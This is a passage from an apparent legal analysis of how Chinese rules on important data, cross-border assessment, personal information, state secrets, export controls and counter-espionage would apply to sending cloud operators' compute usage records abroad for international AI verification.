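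Loeb & Loeb's *China's CAC Answers Questions on Cross-Border Data Transfer in April and May* (2025) uses the term "safe harbor" for the protection given to companies that have not filed. Other summaries distinguish less clearly between filing and exporting. According to Lusheng Law Firm's *CAC reaffirms identification rules for important data*, companies have to file important data, give it extra protection or submit it for assessment only when the authorities publish sector rules or contact them directly. On that reading, the publication of sector rules could also trigger the assessment, but Zhou and colleagues describe the CAC's position differently.

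Once an authority has notified a company that its data is important, or has publicly designated the data as important, the company has two months to apply for an assessment through the provincial cyberspace office if it needs to keep exporting the data. In October 2025, the CAC said it would not extend this period, even for complicated transfers. *China's Cross-Border Data Transfer*, by Qian Zhou, translates the CAC's advice that such companies should prepare their application while the authorities are still identifying the data.

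It is less clear whether exports may continue during the two months. Arnold & Porter reads the October answers as requiring companies to stop until the assessment is complete. Qian Zhou's translation does not expressly tell companies to stop, and it requires an application if the "outbound transfer continues". Stopping is safer and fits better with Article 37 of the Regulations, which requires important data to pass the assessment before it goes abroad. The two months make no difference to a transfer that has not begun. If an authority designates a training-run report as important data before the operator sends it abroad, the operator must pass the assessment first, however long that takes.

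The answers of 30 January 2026 mainly concern personal information. MLex's *Chinese regulator clarifies integration of outbound data transfers regimes* (2026) explains that companies using standard contracts or certification must apply for an assessment if their exports since 1 January exceed certain volumes. The assessment also covers personal data they have already sent by those routes. According to Mondaq's *New Regulations on Personal Information Collection and Use by Internet Applications*, a company that volunteers for an assessment it does not need must still abide by it. This could matter for compute usage records such as customer identity files that an operator sends abroad in bulk.

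The CAC issued another set of questions and answers on 24 July 2026. Mok (2026), in *Questions and Answers on Policies and Regulations for Administration of the Security*, says it covers transfers of human-resources information. MLex's *China clarifies cross-border data rules in push for regulatory certainty* (2026) reports that it contains three questions and describes it as part of an effort to make existing rules more predictable. Neither mentions a change to the rule on notification, so the answers of May 2025 still appear to be the main official guidance on it.

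### Whether a cloud operator is protected if it does not file

A cloud operator that has never filed a catalogue might hope to rely on the CAC's protection from penalties. The argument that it cannot do so is fairly short:

1. The protection covers only companies in sectors without a standard or filing rule.
2. The telecom sector has a published guideline, which covers data centres, and MIIT's trial measures have required telecom companies to file catalogues since January 2023.
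3. An operator with a telecom licence is therefore outside the protection, and the authorities can penalise it for not identifying and filing its important data.

The telecom guideline is only a recommended standard and cannot impose a duty. The operator's duty comes from Article 29 of the Regulations and from MIIT's measures, and the guideline provides criteria for carrying it out. The CAC's condition depends on whether a standard exists, even a non-binding one. Since the CAC named the telecom guideline as one of the published rules, the operator would find it hard to argue that its sector had none.

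MIIT's proposed amendments to the guideline do not help the operator much either, because consulting on changes to a standard does not withdraw the existing version. The same reasoning applies to an AI developer that falls under the industrial guideline. The argument against the operator therefore seems correct.

An operator that has graded its bills and reasonably concluded that they are general data has no important data to declare in them. The risk of a penalty comes from records that match the guideline, such as the utilisation logs of the 12,000-rack campus.

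### Whether a published standard is a public announcement

Suppose the logs match the guideline's entry on monitoring data at key facilities, and no official has contacted the operator about them. The operator has to list them in its catalogue, but it needs an assessment to export them only if MIIT, by publishing the guideline, has "publicly announced" that such logs are important data.

Ding (2025), in *One Key Take-Away from FAQ on Cross-Border Data Transfers*, takes the stricter view that companies have two months to identify their important data and apply for an assessment once an authority publishes classification rules for their sector. On that view, the operator has already missed the deadline. The telecom guideline took effect on 1 October 2024, and even if the two months ran only from the CAC's answers of 30 May 2025, they ended on 30 July 2025.

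The wording of the rules gives this view some support. Neither the 2024 provisions nor the Regulations prescribe a form for the announcement, and the telecom guideline's lists are worded without conditions. Fangda Partners' *China's New Regulation on Network Data Security Management* (2024) also states that catalogues of important data can be found in national standards and negative lists, but that these lack detailed operational guidelines.

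The car industry provides another precedent. The 2025 edition of the Beijing Municipal Government's negative list has an entry for important data identified by the industry's regulators. The entry expressly includes the important data specified in the 2026 national automotive guidance. At least in Beijing, then, officials accept that a published document can determine which data is important without a separate notice to each carmaker.

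On the more lenient view, a guideline only helps companies identify data that may be important. Under Article 29, the announcement covers data that an authority has already confirmed as important, whereas companies use the guideline at the start of the process. If everything that matched a guideline were already designated, the authority would have much less reason to confirm it and notify anyone.

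Several practitioners describe the process this way. Morgan Lewis says businesses report "potential" important data and the authorities then tell them whether it qualifies. Livingston and Nunlist also say the regulator confirms that data is important before a business applies to the CAC. According to the Chambers guide, an exporter must know that the data has been classified as important before it applies, but the classification can come from "relevant regulations" as well as from a regulator, which leaves some room for the stricter view.

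Official documents also offer some support for the view that publishing a standard is not enough to designate data as important. The CAC describes Annex G as providing methods, which fits a tool for finding candidates better than a list of designated data. A 2025 negative list for the credit industry, published on a website of China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM (2025), defines important data as data that the sector's regulator has assessed and determined to be important, including data that the regulator has notified to companies or publicly released. In its answers of May 2025, the CAC treats the existence of a sector standard as relevant to the penalty for not filing, but does not mention it as a condition for exports. If publishing a standard were enough to designate data, the CAC would probably have said so there.

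The car industry precedent is also weaker than it looks, because the automotive guidance comes from government departments and has specific rules for exports, whereas the telecom guideline is only a recommended standard and some of its entries require much more judgement. The guideline does not make clear how to count the racks of the stand-alone AI centre, so a reader could not tell whether the centre's logs were important data. It would therefore be odd to call the guideline a public announcement about those logs.

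On balance, the lenient view seems better for the telecom guideline and for most compute usage records. It does not make the words "publicly announced" redundant, because MIIT could still publish a catalogue that designates types of data for the whole sector. But the campus with 12,000 racks is clearly above the guideline's threshold, and its logs closely match a listed item. An official could reasonably argue that the operator needed no further notice to know the logs' grade.

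### Exporting without having filed

Whatever the status of standards, an operator that has not filed may not qualify for the exemption from assessment. In Sabio's translation, Article 37 of the Regulations exempts a handler that "identifies and declares important data" under state rules, if no authority has notified or announced the data as important. The CAC used similar wording in April 2025. Read literally, this wording requires a company to do its own identification and filing first.

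The 2024 provisions put the duty to file and the exemption in separate sentences, and the May 2025 answers do not make the exemption depend on filing. Zhou and colleagues also leave out this condition when they summarise Article 37. They may be right that filing was not meant to be a condition, but the Regulations outrank the CAC's provisions and are more recent, so an operator that relied on the exemption without filing would be taking a risk. A company that has checked its data and found no important data should be safe under either reading, since it has nothing to declare.

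The exemption is therefore of little use for data that is plainly important. If the operator files its logs in September, the local office may take about a month to reply. On the lenient view, the operator could export the logs during that month without an assessment, but it would be foolish to start a regular transfer that the reply would probably interrupt. The exemption is more useful for records whose status is doubtful, such as a rounded usage total or a training-run report that omits the site and the hardware. The operator can grade these as general data, keep a record of its reasons, and send them abroad unless an authority disagrees.

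### How the authorities can stop a transfer

If officials object to a planned transfer of undesignated data, they can confirm that the data is important and notify the operator without first amending a standard. The rules refer to "relevant departments or regions", so the notice need not come from the CAC. Neither Article 2 of the provisions nor Article 29 of the Regulations requires a waiting period before the notice takes effect. Once it does, the operator must pass an assessment to send the data abroad.

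The authority still has to apply the legal definition, including its requirement that the danger be direct. This should keep an ordinary customer's bill from being designated, but it is a weaker safeguard for records that reveal something about Chinese technology. Chambers considers data on high technology with national-security relevance highly likely to be deemed important, especially data on key components in technology supply chains. A report showing that a Chinese company had trained a large model on 20,000 domestic accelerators would be an obvious candidate.

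Notification seems to affect only later transfers. Under the May 2025 answers, exports made before any notice or announcement are not illegal exports of important data, and Ding also tells companies they need not fear retrospective punishment. If an operator had been sending monthly totals to an international body since January and received a notice in June, the earlier totals would stay abroad, but the June total would need approval.

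The authorities can also act without classifying the data as important. Under Article 12 of the 2024 provisions, local cyberspace offices that find relatively high risks in an export must require the exporter to correct the problems, and the exporter may face legal liability if it refuses. Under Article 51 of the Regulations, regulators that find high security risks in a company's data processing can make the company suspend the relevant services. It is therefore unwise to assume that data graded as general can always be exported.

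Officials would certainly know about an international scheme for sharing compute usage records, though they might never learn of a single bill that an operator sent to a foreign customer's auditor. They could notify the largest operators that their records are important data before the first report under the scheme was due. An operator could ask its regulator about the scheme in advance, but the question might prompt the regulator to designate the data. Any long-term contract to supply records abroad would therefore need a clause that lets the operator stop if it receives a notice.

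## The outbound security assessment

Once an authority has designated a record as important data, the operator must pass the CAC's outbound security assessment to send it abroad. The CAC created the assessment in its 2022 measures and eased it in 2024. In each assessment, the CAC judges a specific transfer to a specific recipient. Suppose MIIT has confirmed that the utilisation logs of the 12,000-rack campus in the running example are important data. The CAC might let the operator send them to a foreign chip maker that is diagnosing faults, but not to a foreign ministry.

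### What counts as an outbound transfer

The CAC (2022) told reporters when it released the measures that remote access counts as an outbound transfer. Giving a foreign regulator a login to the operator's monitoring system would therefore be an outbound transfer, even if the regulator never downloaded a file.

A treaty could keep the logs in China and let foreign verifiers ask only limited questions, such as whether any customer had performed more than 10^24 operations in a given month. The verifiers would still be retrieving data from abroad, but only the answers would leave the country. The operator would then have to classify each answer, and a "no" is much harder to describe as important data than the logs behind it.

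Inspections inside China may avoid the assessment. Arnold & Porter reports that, under the CAC's October 2025 answers, foreign personnel who travel to the mainland and view data there make no outbound transfer if they do not send the data abroad. Inspectors from a treaty body could therefore read the logs on the campus, subject to the separate rules on requests from foreign authorities. But an inspector who copied out the monthly totals and emailed them to headquarters would be exporting them. A one-line finding that the campus had complied would reveal far less, though the CAC has not said how it would treat such a finding.

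### The application

The operator begins with a self-assessment. According to DigiChina's translation, *Outbound Data Transfer Security Assessment Measures* (2022), this must cover the purpose and necessity of the transfer, the scale and sensitivity of the data, the recipient's ability to protect it, the risk of leaks or misuse after the transfer, and the terms of the planned contract. The operator must finish the self-assessment within the three months before it applies, according to Feng, Lu and Xue's *Chinese guidelines for security assessments of outbound data transfers*.

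The report is fairly intrusive. An official template, *数据出境风险自评估报告（模板）*, requires the applicant to identify its shareholders and ultimate controller, the network links that will carry the data, the data centres that will hold it in China and abroad, and any further recipients. The CAC simplified the paperwork in June 2025, but an applicant must still know a lot about the recipient's systems. A chip maker would probably answer such questions for a customer, but a foreign ministry might refuse to tell a Chinese company where its servers are.

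The operator files the report, the draft contract and an application letter with its provincial cyberspace office, which passes complete applications to the CAC. The measures set these time limits:

| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Check that the application is complete | Provincial cyberspace office | 5 working days |
| Decide whether to accept it | CAC | 7 working days |
| Carry out the assessment | CAC, with other departments and specialist agencies | 45 working days, or longer in complicated cases |
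| Ask for the result to be reconsidered | Operator | 15 working days after receiving it |

The first three steps add up to 57 working days, or about 80 calendar days without public holidays. An operator that applied on the first day of the 145-day training run might have an answer a little after the halfway point. The American proposal of 2024 would have given providers 15 days to report a run, and an operator could not meet such a deadline if it applied separately for each report. It would need advance approval for a regular series of reports, and its application would have to describe them precisely enough for the CAC to judge runs that had not yet happened.

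The CAC organises the review with other State Council departments, so MIIT would very likely take part in reviewing data-centre logs. If the operator objects to the result, it can ask only the CAC to reconsider, and the CAC's second decision is final under the measures.

### Necessity

Under Article 8 of the measures, reviewers consider whether the transfer is lawful, proper and necessary. A chip maker needs fault logs for work the operator hired it to do, whereas a foreign ministry wants them for its own policy purposes. The operator's only business reason for supplying the ministry may be to keep its access to that country's market or technology. A Chinese reviewer might well see that reason as foreign pressure and give it little weight.

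The CAC has explained necessity in detail only for personal information. The factors in its April 2025 answers, translated by Geopolitechs, include a direct link to the purpose, the smallest sufficient scope and the shortest sufficient retention. If reviewers applied the same factors to important data, they would ask why a verifier needed the logs. A foreign official needs only one number to learn whether the run in the example exceeded 10^26 operations, but the run's logs would come to about 20 terabytes at 80 bytes a second from each accelerator.

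The verifier would reply that the number is of little use unless somebody can check it against the logs. Chinese data law therefore conflicts with the aims of verification, because a request limited to the data that looks necessary may not provide enough to detect cheating. Letting inspectors check the logs inside China and send only the number abroad would reduce the conflict. A treaty that China had joined would also reduce it, since the Chinese government would already have accepted the purpose of the transfer.

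### The recipient's laws

Reviewers also assess how the laws, policies and cybersecurity environment of the recipient's country would affect the data. They compare the recipient's level of protection with Chinese law and mandatory national standards. If the recipient were a foreign ministry, the operator would have to explain which courts, legislators and agencies could demand the records from it. The operator could describe the present law, but neither it nor the ministry could promise that the legislature would not change it.

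This criterion is hard to apply to an international body. The measures refer to the country or region where the recipient is located, but a treaty body might have its headquarters in one state, its servers in another and staff from dozens more. Such bodies also commonly have legal immunities in their host country, which would help prevent local courts from obtaining the records but would make it harder to hold the body responsible for a leak. If member states could download the records, reviewers would have good reason to examine every member's laws.

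### Onward use and the contract

The operator and the recipient must sign a contract or "another document with legal effect". Article 9 requires this document to state what the recipient will use the data for, where and for how long it will store the data, and what will happen to the data afterwards. The document must also restrict transfers to anyone else, provide for liability, and set out how disputes will be settled.

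A foreign regulator would find several of these terms hard to accept. If the US Department of Commerce received training-run reports, as it proposed in 2024, the CAC would almost certainly want to know whether the Department's export-control bureau, BIS, could read a report that named the accelerators. The Department would be unlikely to promise that BIS could not, and Chinese reviewers could not easily check such a promise.

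A treaty body has a similar problem for a different reason. Part of its job is to tell its members about suspected breaches, which a complete ban on sharing would prevent. A contract could let the body share its conclusions but not the underlying records, although a member accused of a secret training run and its accusers would presumably both demand to see the evidence. Deleting reports after a year would limit the damage from a leak, but inspectors might need old reports to notice that several small runs were parts of a large one.

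Governments and international organisations seldom accept liability to a private company, least of all under another country's law. The phrase "another document with legal effect" could cover a formal undertaking instead of a commercial contract. But the measures describe a document between the data handler and the recipient, so an agreement between two governments would not literally satisfy them. Under Article 2, laws and administrative regulations that provide otherwise prevail over the measures, so the State Council could solve this by issuing a regulation with a special procedure for records due under a treaty.

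### How long an approval lasts

An approval originally lasted two years. The 2024 provisions lengthened this to three, and the CAC can extend it by another three if the operator applies 60 working days before it expires. National Law Review's *China Releases Updated Guidance on the Application for Security Assessment* (2025) lists the conditions for an extension. The purpose, scope and recipients must stay the same, the contract must still comply with Article 9, and the operator must have complied with the approval and had no major incident. The volume of important data, measured in megabytes, gigabytes or terabytes, may grow by no more than 20 per cent over the approved volume for the previous three years.

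The cap on volume is a poor fit for compute usage records. An operator with approval to export logs from 20,000 accelerators could extend the approval to cover 24,000 if it took readings at the same rate, but adding more would require a new application. Training-run reports are tiny, but an operator that had sent ten in the first three years and expected to send thirteen in the next three would also exceed the cap. Yet a report on a customer's next run would be no longer if the run were ten times larger, though a foreign government would find it far more interesting.

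Some changes require a new assessment before the three years are over. DigiChina's translation lists changes in the purpose, scope or type of data, a longer retention period abroad, and changes in the recipient's control, the contract or the law of the recipient's country, where these affect the security of the data. Routine system upgrades generally do not require one, according to Arnold & Porter. The operator would probably need a new assessment from the CAC if a treaty body admitted a new member with access to the records, or if the legislature in a foreign ministry's country gave intelligence agencies access to them.

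The CAC can also order the operator to stop an approved transfer if it finds that the transfer no longer meets the requirements. The operator must then correct the problem and apply again. This is a serious weakness for a verification scheme, because reports could stop just when relations between the parties were at their worst.

### How often the CAC says yes

According to its April 2025 answers, the CAC had completed 298 assessments by March 2025, 44 of which involved important data. It refused 7 of those 44 (15.9 per cent). The 44 applications covered 509 items of important data, and the CAC allowed 325 of them (63.9 per cent) to leave the country.

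The gap between the two rates suggests that the CAC often approves part of an application. If it had accepted or rejected every application as a whole, the seven failed applications would have contained all 184 refused items, an average of about 26 each, compared with fewer than 9 in the average successful application. It therefore makes sense for an operator to list its logs, totals and training-run reports as separate items, so that the CAC can refuse one and allow the others.

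According to Wang Qi, a CAC official quoted in Chik's *China approved more than 90 per cent of overseas data transfers*, most applications that failed in 2024 lacked the consent that the law requires from individuals. A few failed because the need to export important data was too weak or the security risk was too high. An application to send logs to a foreign government would more likely fail for one of these two reasons than for lack of consent.

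The figures show that an important grade is far from an automatic ban on export, but they are much less useful for predicting whether a particular compute usage record would be approved. The CAC did not break them down by industry or type of recipient, and nothing in them suggests that any applicant wanted to send data to a foreign government. Companies with hopeless cases probably did not apply, which would make approval look more likely than it is. The numbers are also small enough that three more refusals would have raised the refusal rate to 23 per cent. The count ends less than six months after the telecom guideline took effect, so it may include few data-centre operators or none.

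A reasonable guess is that an operator with a clear business need and a private recipient would have a fair chance of approval for at least part of its data. The chance would be much lower if the recipient were a foreign regulator, unless the Chinese government supported the transfer.

### Personal information in customer identity files

A customer identity file, record (a), is usually general data, but it names people. For the AI company in the running example, these are a few contact persons and beneficial owners. Exports of personal information have their own thresholds, which the 2024 provisions relaxed. Under the 2022 measures, a company that handled the personal information of more than a million people needed an assessment to send even one person's details abroad. In Hao's translation of the provisions, what matters is how many people's information the company has exported since 1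 January of the current year. For operators outside critical information infrastructure, the rules are:

| People whose information has gone abroad since 1 January | If it is ordinary personal information | If it is sensitive personal information |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10,000 | No export procedure | Standard contract or certification |
| 10,000 to just under 100,000 | No export procedure | Assessment |
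| 100,000 to just under 1 million | Standard contract or certification | Assessment |
| 1 million or more | Assessment | Assessment |

Suppose that a foreign scheme asks for the identity files of an operator's 300 largest customers, and that each file names five contact persons and three beneficial owners:

- 300 × 5 = 1,500 contact persons
- 300 × 3 = 900 beneficial owners
- 1,500 + 900 = 2,400 people, or 2.4 per cent of the lowest threshold for ordinary personal information

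The operator would need 12,500 customers of this kind to reach 100,000 people, and 125,000 to reach a million. But the total includes the company's other exports in the same year, so a cloud company that also serves millions of consumers might be close to a threshold before it sends any business files. *个人信息出境标准合同备案指南（第二版）*, the guide to filing standard contracts, forbids dividing a large export into smaller ones to avoid an assessment.

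Sensitive information is the more likely complication. A practice guide from the Beijing Lawyers Association (2024) defines it as information whose leak or misuse could easily harm a person's dignity, safety or property, and gives financial accounts as an example. An owner's private bank account is therefore sensitive, though a company's account is not personal information. A scan of an owner's passport might also be sensitive because of the risk of fraud. If all 900 owners' files contained such details, the operator would be far below the threshold of 10,000 people for an assessment, but it would need a standard contract or certification. Removing the account numbers and scans could avoid that requirement.

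The provisions also exempt some transfers regardless of size, but few of these exemptions help a cloud operator. One covers transfers necessary for a contract with the individual, such as a hotel booking. The contact person at an AI company is not a party to the company's contract for computing power, and sending that person's details to a foreign regulator is hardly necessary to perform it. Another covers employees' information for cross-border staff management, which could apply to the operator's own engineers but not to its customers' staff. None of these exemptions covers personal information that is itself important data, as a register of more than a million people would be under the telecom guideline.

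Even an exempt operator must tell people about the transfer, obtain any consent the law requires and assess the effect on their privacy. Obtaining consent from beneficial owners could be tedious because they may never have dealt with the operator. Asking for it when the customer signs the contract would be much easier than contacting 900 people after a foreign request arrives.

Operators of critical information infrastructure get no exemption for small volumes, so they need an assessment to send any personal information abroad unless another exemption applies. If the authorities had designated the operator in the example as one of these, exporting the AI company's file would require an assessment even though it names only eight people. According to Chambers, these operators must also store personal information and important data in China, and may send it abroad only when strictly necessary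 for business.

### Core data

Neither the 2022 measures nor the 2024 provisions mention core data, so an operator would be unwise to rely on the exemption for data that no authority has designated. MIIT's trial measures require an assessment for core data, which implies that approval is possible in principle. In practice, approval would be very hard to obtain, because the CAC approves a transfer only if it will not endanger national security or the public interest.

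If China classed a national registry of accelerators as core data, foreign parties would probably see extracts or inspect the registry inside China rather than receive a copy.

### Records generated outside China

The assessment covers data that a company collects or produces through its operations in mainland China. If the AI company did half of its training in Malaysia, the logs of the Malaysian data centre would normally not be covered, even if a Chinese company owned the building. The customer's nationality does not matter either, so logs of a German company's work on the Chinese campus would be covered.

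The provisions are harder to apply to mixed records. For example, the operator's engineers in China might monitor the Malaysian machines and keep the logs on Chinese servers. The provisions expressly exempt foreign personal information that a company processes in China and sends back without adding domestic personal information or important data, but they have no matching clause for machine logs. The operator could argue that its Malaysian operations produced the logs, but an official might answer that the engineers collected them in China. The operator would avoid this dispute by keeping a copy in Malaysia.

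A worldwide total of accelerator-hours comes partly from the Chinese operations. Anyone who knew the Malaysian figure could subtract it to get the Chinese one, so the operator should grade the worldwide total as carefully as it would a Chinese total.

Companies can still face legal risk when the assessment does not apply. Article 2 of the State Council's 2024 Regulations provides for legal liability when data processing abroad harms China's national security or public interests, or the lawful rights of its citizens and organisations. A Malaysian subsidiary that gave a foreign government a list of Chinese defence customers would probably cause trouble for its parent company, wherever it compiled the list.

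### Penalties and enforcement

The 2022 measures leave penalties to the main data laws. Under Article 46 of the Data Security Law, the authorities can fine a company between 100,000 and 1 million yuan for illegally sending important data abroad. In serious cases the fine is between 1 million and 10 million yuan, and the authorities may also suspend the business or revoke its licences. They can also fine each responsible manager up to 1 million yuan.

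The maximum fines for personal information are higher. China Briefing's *Lessons From the RMB 10 Million Ctrip PIPL Fine* (2026) explains that a company normally first receives a warning and an order to correct the violation, and can be fined up to 1 million yuan if it refuses. For serious violations, the fine can reach 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of the previous year's turnover. A large cloud company could therefore be fined more for mishandling its customer register than for illegally exporting the logs of its biggest campus.

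The two best-known cases concern personal information. In September 2025, Chinese police announced a penalty against Dior's Shanghai company, which had sent customers' information to its head office in France without an assessment, a standard contract or certification. In July 2026, the Shanghai cyberspace office disclosed that it had fined the Shanghai branch of the travel company Ctrip 10 million yuan for exporting personal information without meeting the assessment requirements. China Briefing calls this the highest fine so far under the cross-border data rules.

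The Shanghai office did not say exactly what Ctrip had done. Since the provisions exempt transfers that are necessary for flight and hotel bookings, China Briefing infers that the company exported more than its bookings required. If so, regulators are reading the contract exemption narrowly, as the CAC said in October 2025 that companies should do. That could make it harder for a cloud operator to use the exemption for reports to a foreign regulator by describing them as part of its service to customers.

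Both companies handled the details of many consumers, so the cases are weak evidence of how the authorities would treat an operator that exported machine logs or a single training-run report. But they show that regulators now punish well-known companies for skipping the export procedures, and Chambers expects enforcement to intensify in 2026. Most officials would consider it more serious for an operator to send designated logs to a foreign government without approval than for a travel company to send too many booking details to an affiliate.

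## State secrets, export controls and other confidentiality laws

A compute usage record that no authority has designated as important data may still have to stay in China, because the CAC's exemption removes only the need for an outbound security assessment. Articles 25 and 53 of the Data Security Law leave export-controlled data and state secrets to separate laws, which have their own tests and don't use the thresholds in the telecom guideline. Under those laws, a one-page bill for a weapons laboratory can be harder to export than 20 terabytes of commercial training logs.

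### State secrets

The revised Law on Guarding State Secrets took effect on 1 May 2024. Under Article 2, information is a state secret only if it concerns national security and interests, has been classified through the legal procedure, and is restricted to a limited group of people for a limited time. Article 13 lists defence, science and technology, and economic and social development among the fields that can contain secrets. Almost any large AI project belongs to one of these fields, so the classification requirement protects an ordinary company more than the limits on subject matter do.

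State bodies and entities that handle state secrets have the power to classify information, which is exercised by their heads or people the heads appoint. Central and provincial bodies can use all three levels of secrecy, while city-level bodies can use only the lower two. A commercial cloud company normally has no power to classify, and Article 22 forbids secrecy markings on material that is not secret. The secrecy authorities define what each field should classify, but they need to publish these definitions only "within the relevant scope", so an operator may never see the one that covers its customer.

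The customer therefore matters far more than the type of record. The private project in the running example is probably not classified. If a missile institute rented 200 accelerators for two weeks, its bill for 67,200 accelerator-hours would be about a thousandth the size of the AI company's. But if the institute had classified the project, a bill naming it could disclose a state secret, and a training-run report almost certainly would.

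Even a customer's name can be sensitive. The National Data Administration's *全国数据资源统计调查制度* (2025), the rules for a national survey of data resources, require secret defence manufacturers to give their public name, not their confidential factory designation. A customer identity file containing both would reveal that they belong to the same manufacturer.

Commercial operators should rarely encounter cases involving state secrets. Article 31 prohibits storing or processing state secrets on ordinary information systems, so classified training runs belong on separate, approved clusters. Article 42 requires a state body that outsources secret work to sign a confidentiality agreement with the contractor. An operator that has signed one can ask the customer which records it covers.

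State laboratories are harder to assess because many do both open and secret research, so the operator would have to ask about each project. State funding does not make a laboratory's bills secret. The State Council's implementing regulations (国务院, 2024) also forbid state bodies to classify matters that the law requires them to publish. If the status of a matter is unclear or disputed, the national or a provincial secrecy department decides.

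Totals could become secret when combined. Article 36 requires the secrecy authorities to guard against leaks caused by gathering or linking data, and state bodies must protect data that becomes secret in this way. This is a greater concern for a ministry's register of every large cluster than for one company's monthly sales.

The place of disclosure matters less for state secrets than for important data. Foreign inspectors who read important data inside China may avoid the outbound security assessment. But Article 37 of the secrecy law also regulates the disclosure of state secrets to organisations that foreigners have set up in China, and to foreign staff who need them for their work, so opening an office near the campus would not help a treaty body read a log classified as a state secret.

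### Work secrets

Article 64 covers a lesser category, "work secrets". These are matters that state bodies, or entities handling state secrets, produce or obtain while carrying out their functions. They are not state secrets, but a leak would have some adverse effect. The law leaves their protection to separate rules.

Some foreign companies feared that the category would cover ordinary business information. Geotechnopolit, in *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?*, argues that the category mainly binds officials. The term already appeared in the Civil Servant Law of 2005, and the American government has a similar category for sensitive but unclassified information. The article concedes that the wording is ambiguous and says that the later rules should not extend the duty to ordinary businesses.

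The narrower reading fits Article 64 better, since a cloud company does not perform a state function when it bills a customer. Under this reading, two copies of the same record can have different statuses. If an operator files its monthly totals with MIIT, the ministry might treat its copy as a work secret, while the operator's copy remains a business record. A state laboratory's account of the accelerators it rents could also be a work secret, and an operator that obtained it from the laboratory in confidence would be unwise to send it abroad.

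### Export controls and technical data

China controls technology exports through two systems. JETRO's *輸出禁止・輸出制限技術目録の改正* (2025), a briefing that a law firm wrote for Japan's trade-promotion agency, compares them. Under the Foreign Trade Law, a catalogue lists technologies that companies may not export or need a licence to export. The Export Control Law covers dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. Announcement 28 of 2025, which revised the catalogue, places dual-use technology under the export-control system.

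Article 2 of the Export Control Law covers technical documents and other data related to controlled items, so sending a file abroad can require a licence even if no equipment leaves China. But the data must relate to an item on the dual-use list or under a temporary control, and a general connection with AI is not enough.

A run report that lists only the number of operations, the dates and the site discloses very little technology. A report that explains the model's architecture, training settings and methods for keeping 20,000 accelerators working together is much closer to a transfer of know-how, which the catalogue system expressly covers.

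The catalogue system applies to transfers through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation. A company might argue that a compulsory report to a foreign regulator is none of these, although the argument is weaker if the company files the report to keep its access to a foreign market. The argument would not work for dual-use data because, according to JETRO, the dual-use controls cover any supply by a Chinese person or company to a foreign one, as well as transfers out of the country.

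### AI and computing in the catalogue

China's current export-control catalogue has little to do with the size of training runs. *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, shows that the July 2025 revision added battery technology and changed the entries on metals, but not those on AI. The Beijing Municipal Government's 2024 negative list names three entries relevant to AI companies: 086501X in software and IT services, 083908X in computer and electronics manufacturing, and 087405X in professional technical services. Since 2020, the catalogue has also restricted speech recognition, speech synthesis and personalised recommendation technology, none of which an operator's bill would reveal.

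China's technology export controls may become much broader. On 16 October 2026, two ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 14 to the prohibited category and 26 to the restricted one. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) counts 23 additions in AI. They include computing clusters, according to The News International's *China proposes tighter AI export controls amid US rivalry* (2026).

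荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, a Chinese magazine article, gives the main conditions for large models and agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own:

| Technology | Proposed control | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Ban | Training on China's core data |
| AI agents | Ban | High performance, and use mainly in critical infrastructure, defence or core government work |
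| Large models | Licence | Training on China's important data |
| Core technology of large models | Licence | At least 10^26 operations, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the global top ten |

荣 reports that the ministries introduced a temporary duty to register exports before the new catalogue takes effect. The headline of Chan's *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (2026), which suggests that the restrictions are already in force, is therefore partly right. So is China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026), which still described them as proposed on 2 November.

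The training run in the example used 10^26 operations, so it exactly meets the proposed condition. If the draft became law, the AI company would need a licence to export the model's core technology. A bare run report would be evidence that the technology is restricted, but it would not contain that technology. The compute bill would be weaker evidence, since it allows only a rough estimate of the run's size.

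Companies may still become more reluctant to report their compute totals, because a foreign scheme with a threshold of 10^26 operations would cover the same models whose technology China proposes to restrict. Chinese officials could also easily compare each reported total with the company's licence applications.

The draft exempts technology that has entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers, as well as the use of models through apps and online interfaces. 荣 gives the example of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which ranks in the global top ten but has published weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). The closed model ERNIE 5.0 would not qualify for the exemption. Publishing the weights does not necessarily disclose how the developer trained the model, so a confidential technical report on an open model could still contain restricted technology.

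The inclusion of computing clusters could affect utilisation logs. Logs that show how the operator connects and schedules 20,000 accelerators might disclose cluster technology, but hourly averages of power draw would not. If China also added such technology to the dual-use list, an operator that exported detailed logs without a licence could be fined 500,000 to 3 million yuan, even if it earned little or nothing from the transfer.

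*贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a trade bulletin from a Shenzhen government centre, describes a State Council order in force since 15 September 2026. The order lets officials bar Chinese citizens from leaving the country for breaking export control or technology export rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. It sets no maximum length for the ban, so an engineer who sent a technical report abroad without a licence might be unable to leave China for years.

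### Counter-espionage

The Counter-Espionage Law, as revised in 2023, is the least predictable of these laws. Article 4 defines espionage to include stealing, buying or illegally providing state secrets, intelligence and "other documents, data, materials and articles" related to national security and interests. The foreign party can be an institution, organisation or individual other than a spy agency, so a commerce ministry or a treaty body could be the recipient.

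The provision has no grading table and can apply to data that no one has designated, so an employee cannot be sure that a record falls outside it merely because the operator graded the record as general data. The word "illegally" offers some protection when an operator supplies its own data. If the operator has the right to hold a record and has completed every necessary export procedure, it is hard to see why providing the record would be illegal, though the law does not say this explicitly.

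The risk depends heavily on how somebody compiles the record. An accountant who sends a foreign customer its own bill has little to fear. But if a foreign consultancy pays an engineer to collect unpublished occupancy figures from ten campuses, along with the names of any defence tenants, that looks much more like the conduct the law describes. Each figure might seem harmless, but the engineer probably has no right to disclose them, and the collection would help a foreign government assess China's AI capacity.

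Geotechnopolit argues that observers have exaggerated the danger of China's recent security laws for foreign businesses, but acknowledges that investigations of foreign consulting companies have added to those businesses' concerns. Operators would be sensible to send records through an approved corporate channel rather than let individual employees answer foreign questionnaires. Even then, staff preparing reports for a foreign government would want written evidence that the Chinese authorities knew about the arrangement.

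### When the state holds the figures

A government could share its own statistics instead of asking companies for their records. The National Data Administration's survey collects figures on computing power, measured in teraflops (trillions of operations per second). Central state-owned enterprises, banks and data-service companies report their capacity once a year. National and key state laboratories report both owned and rented capacity.

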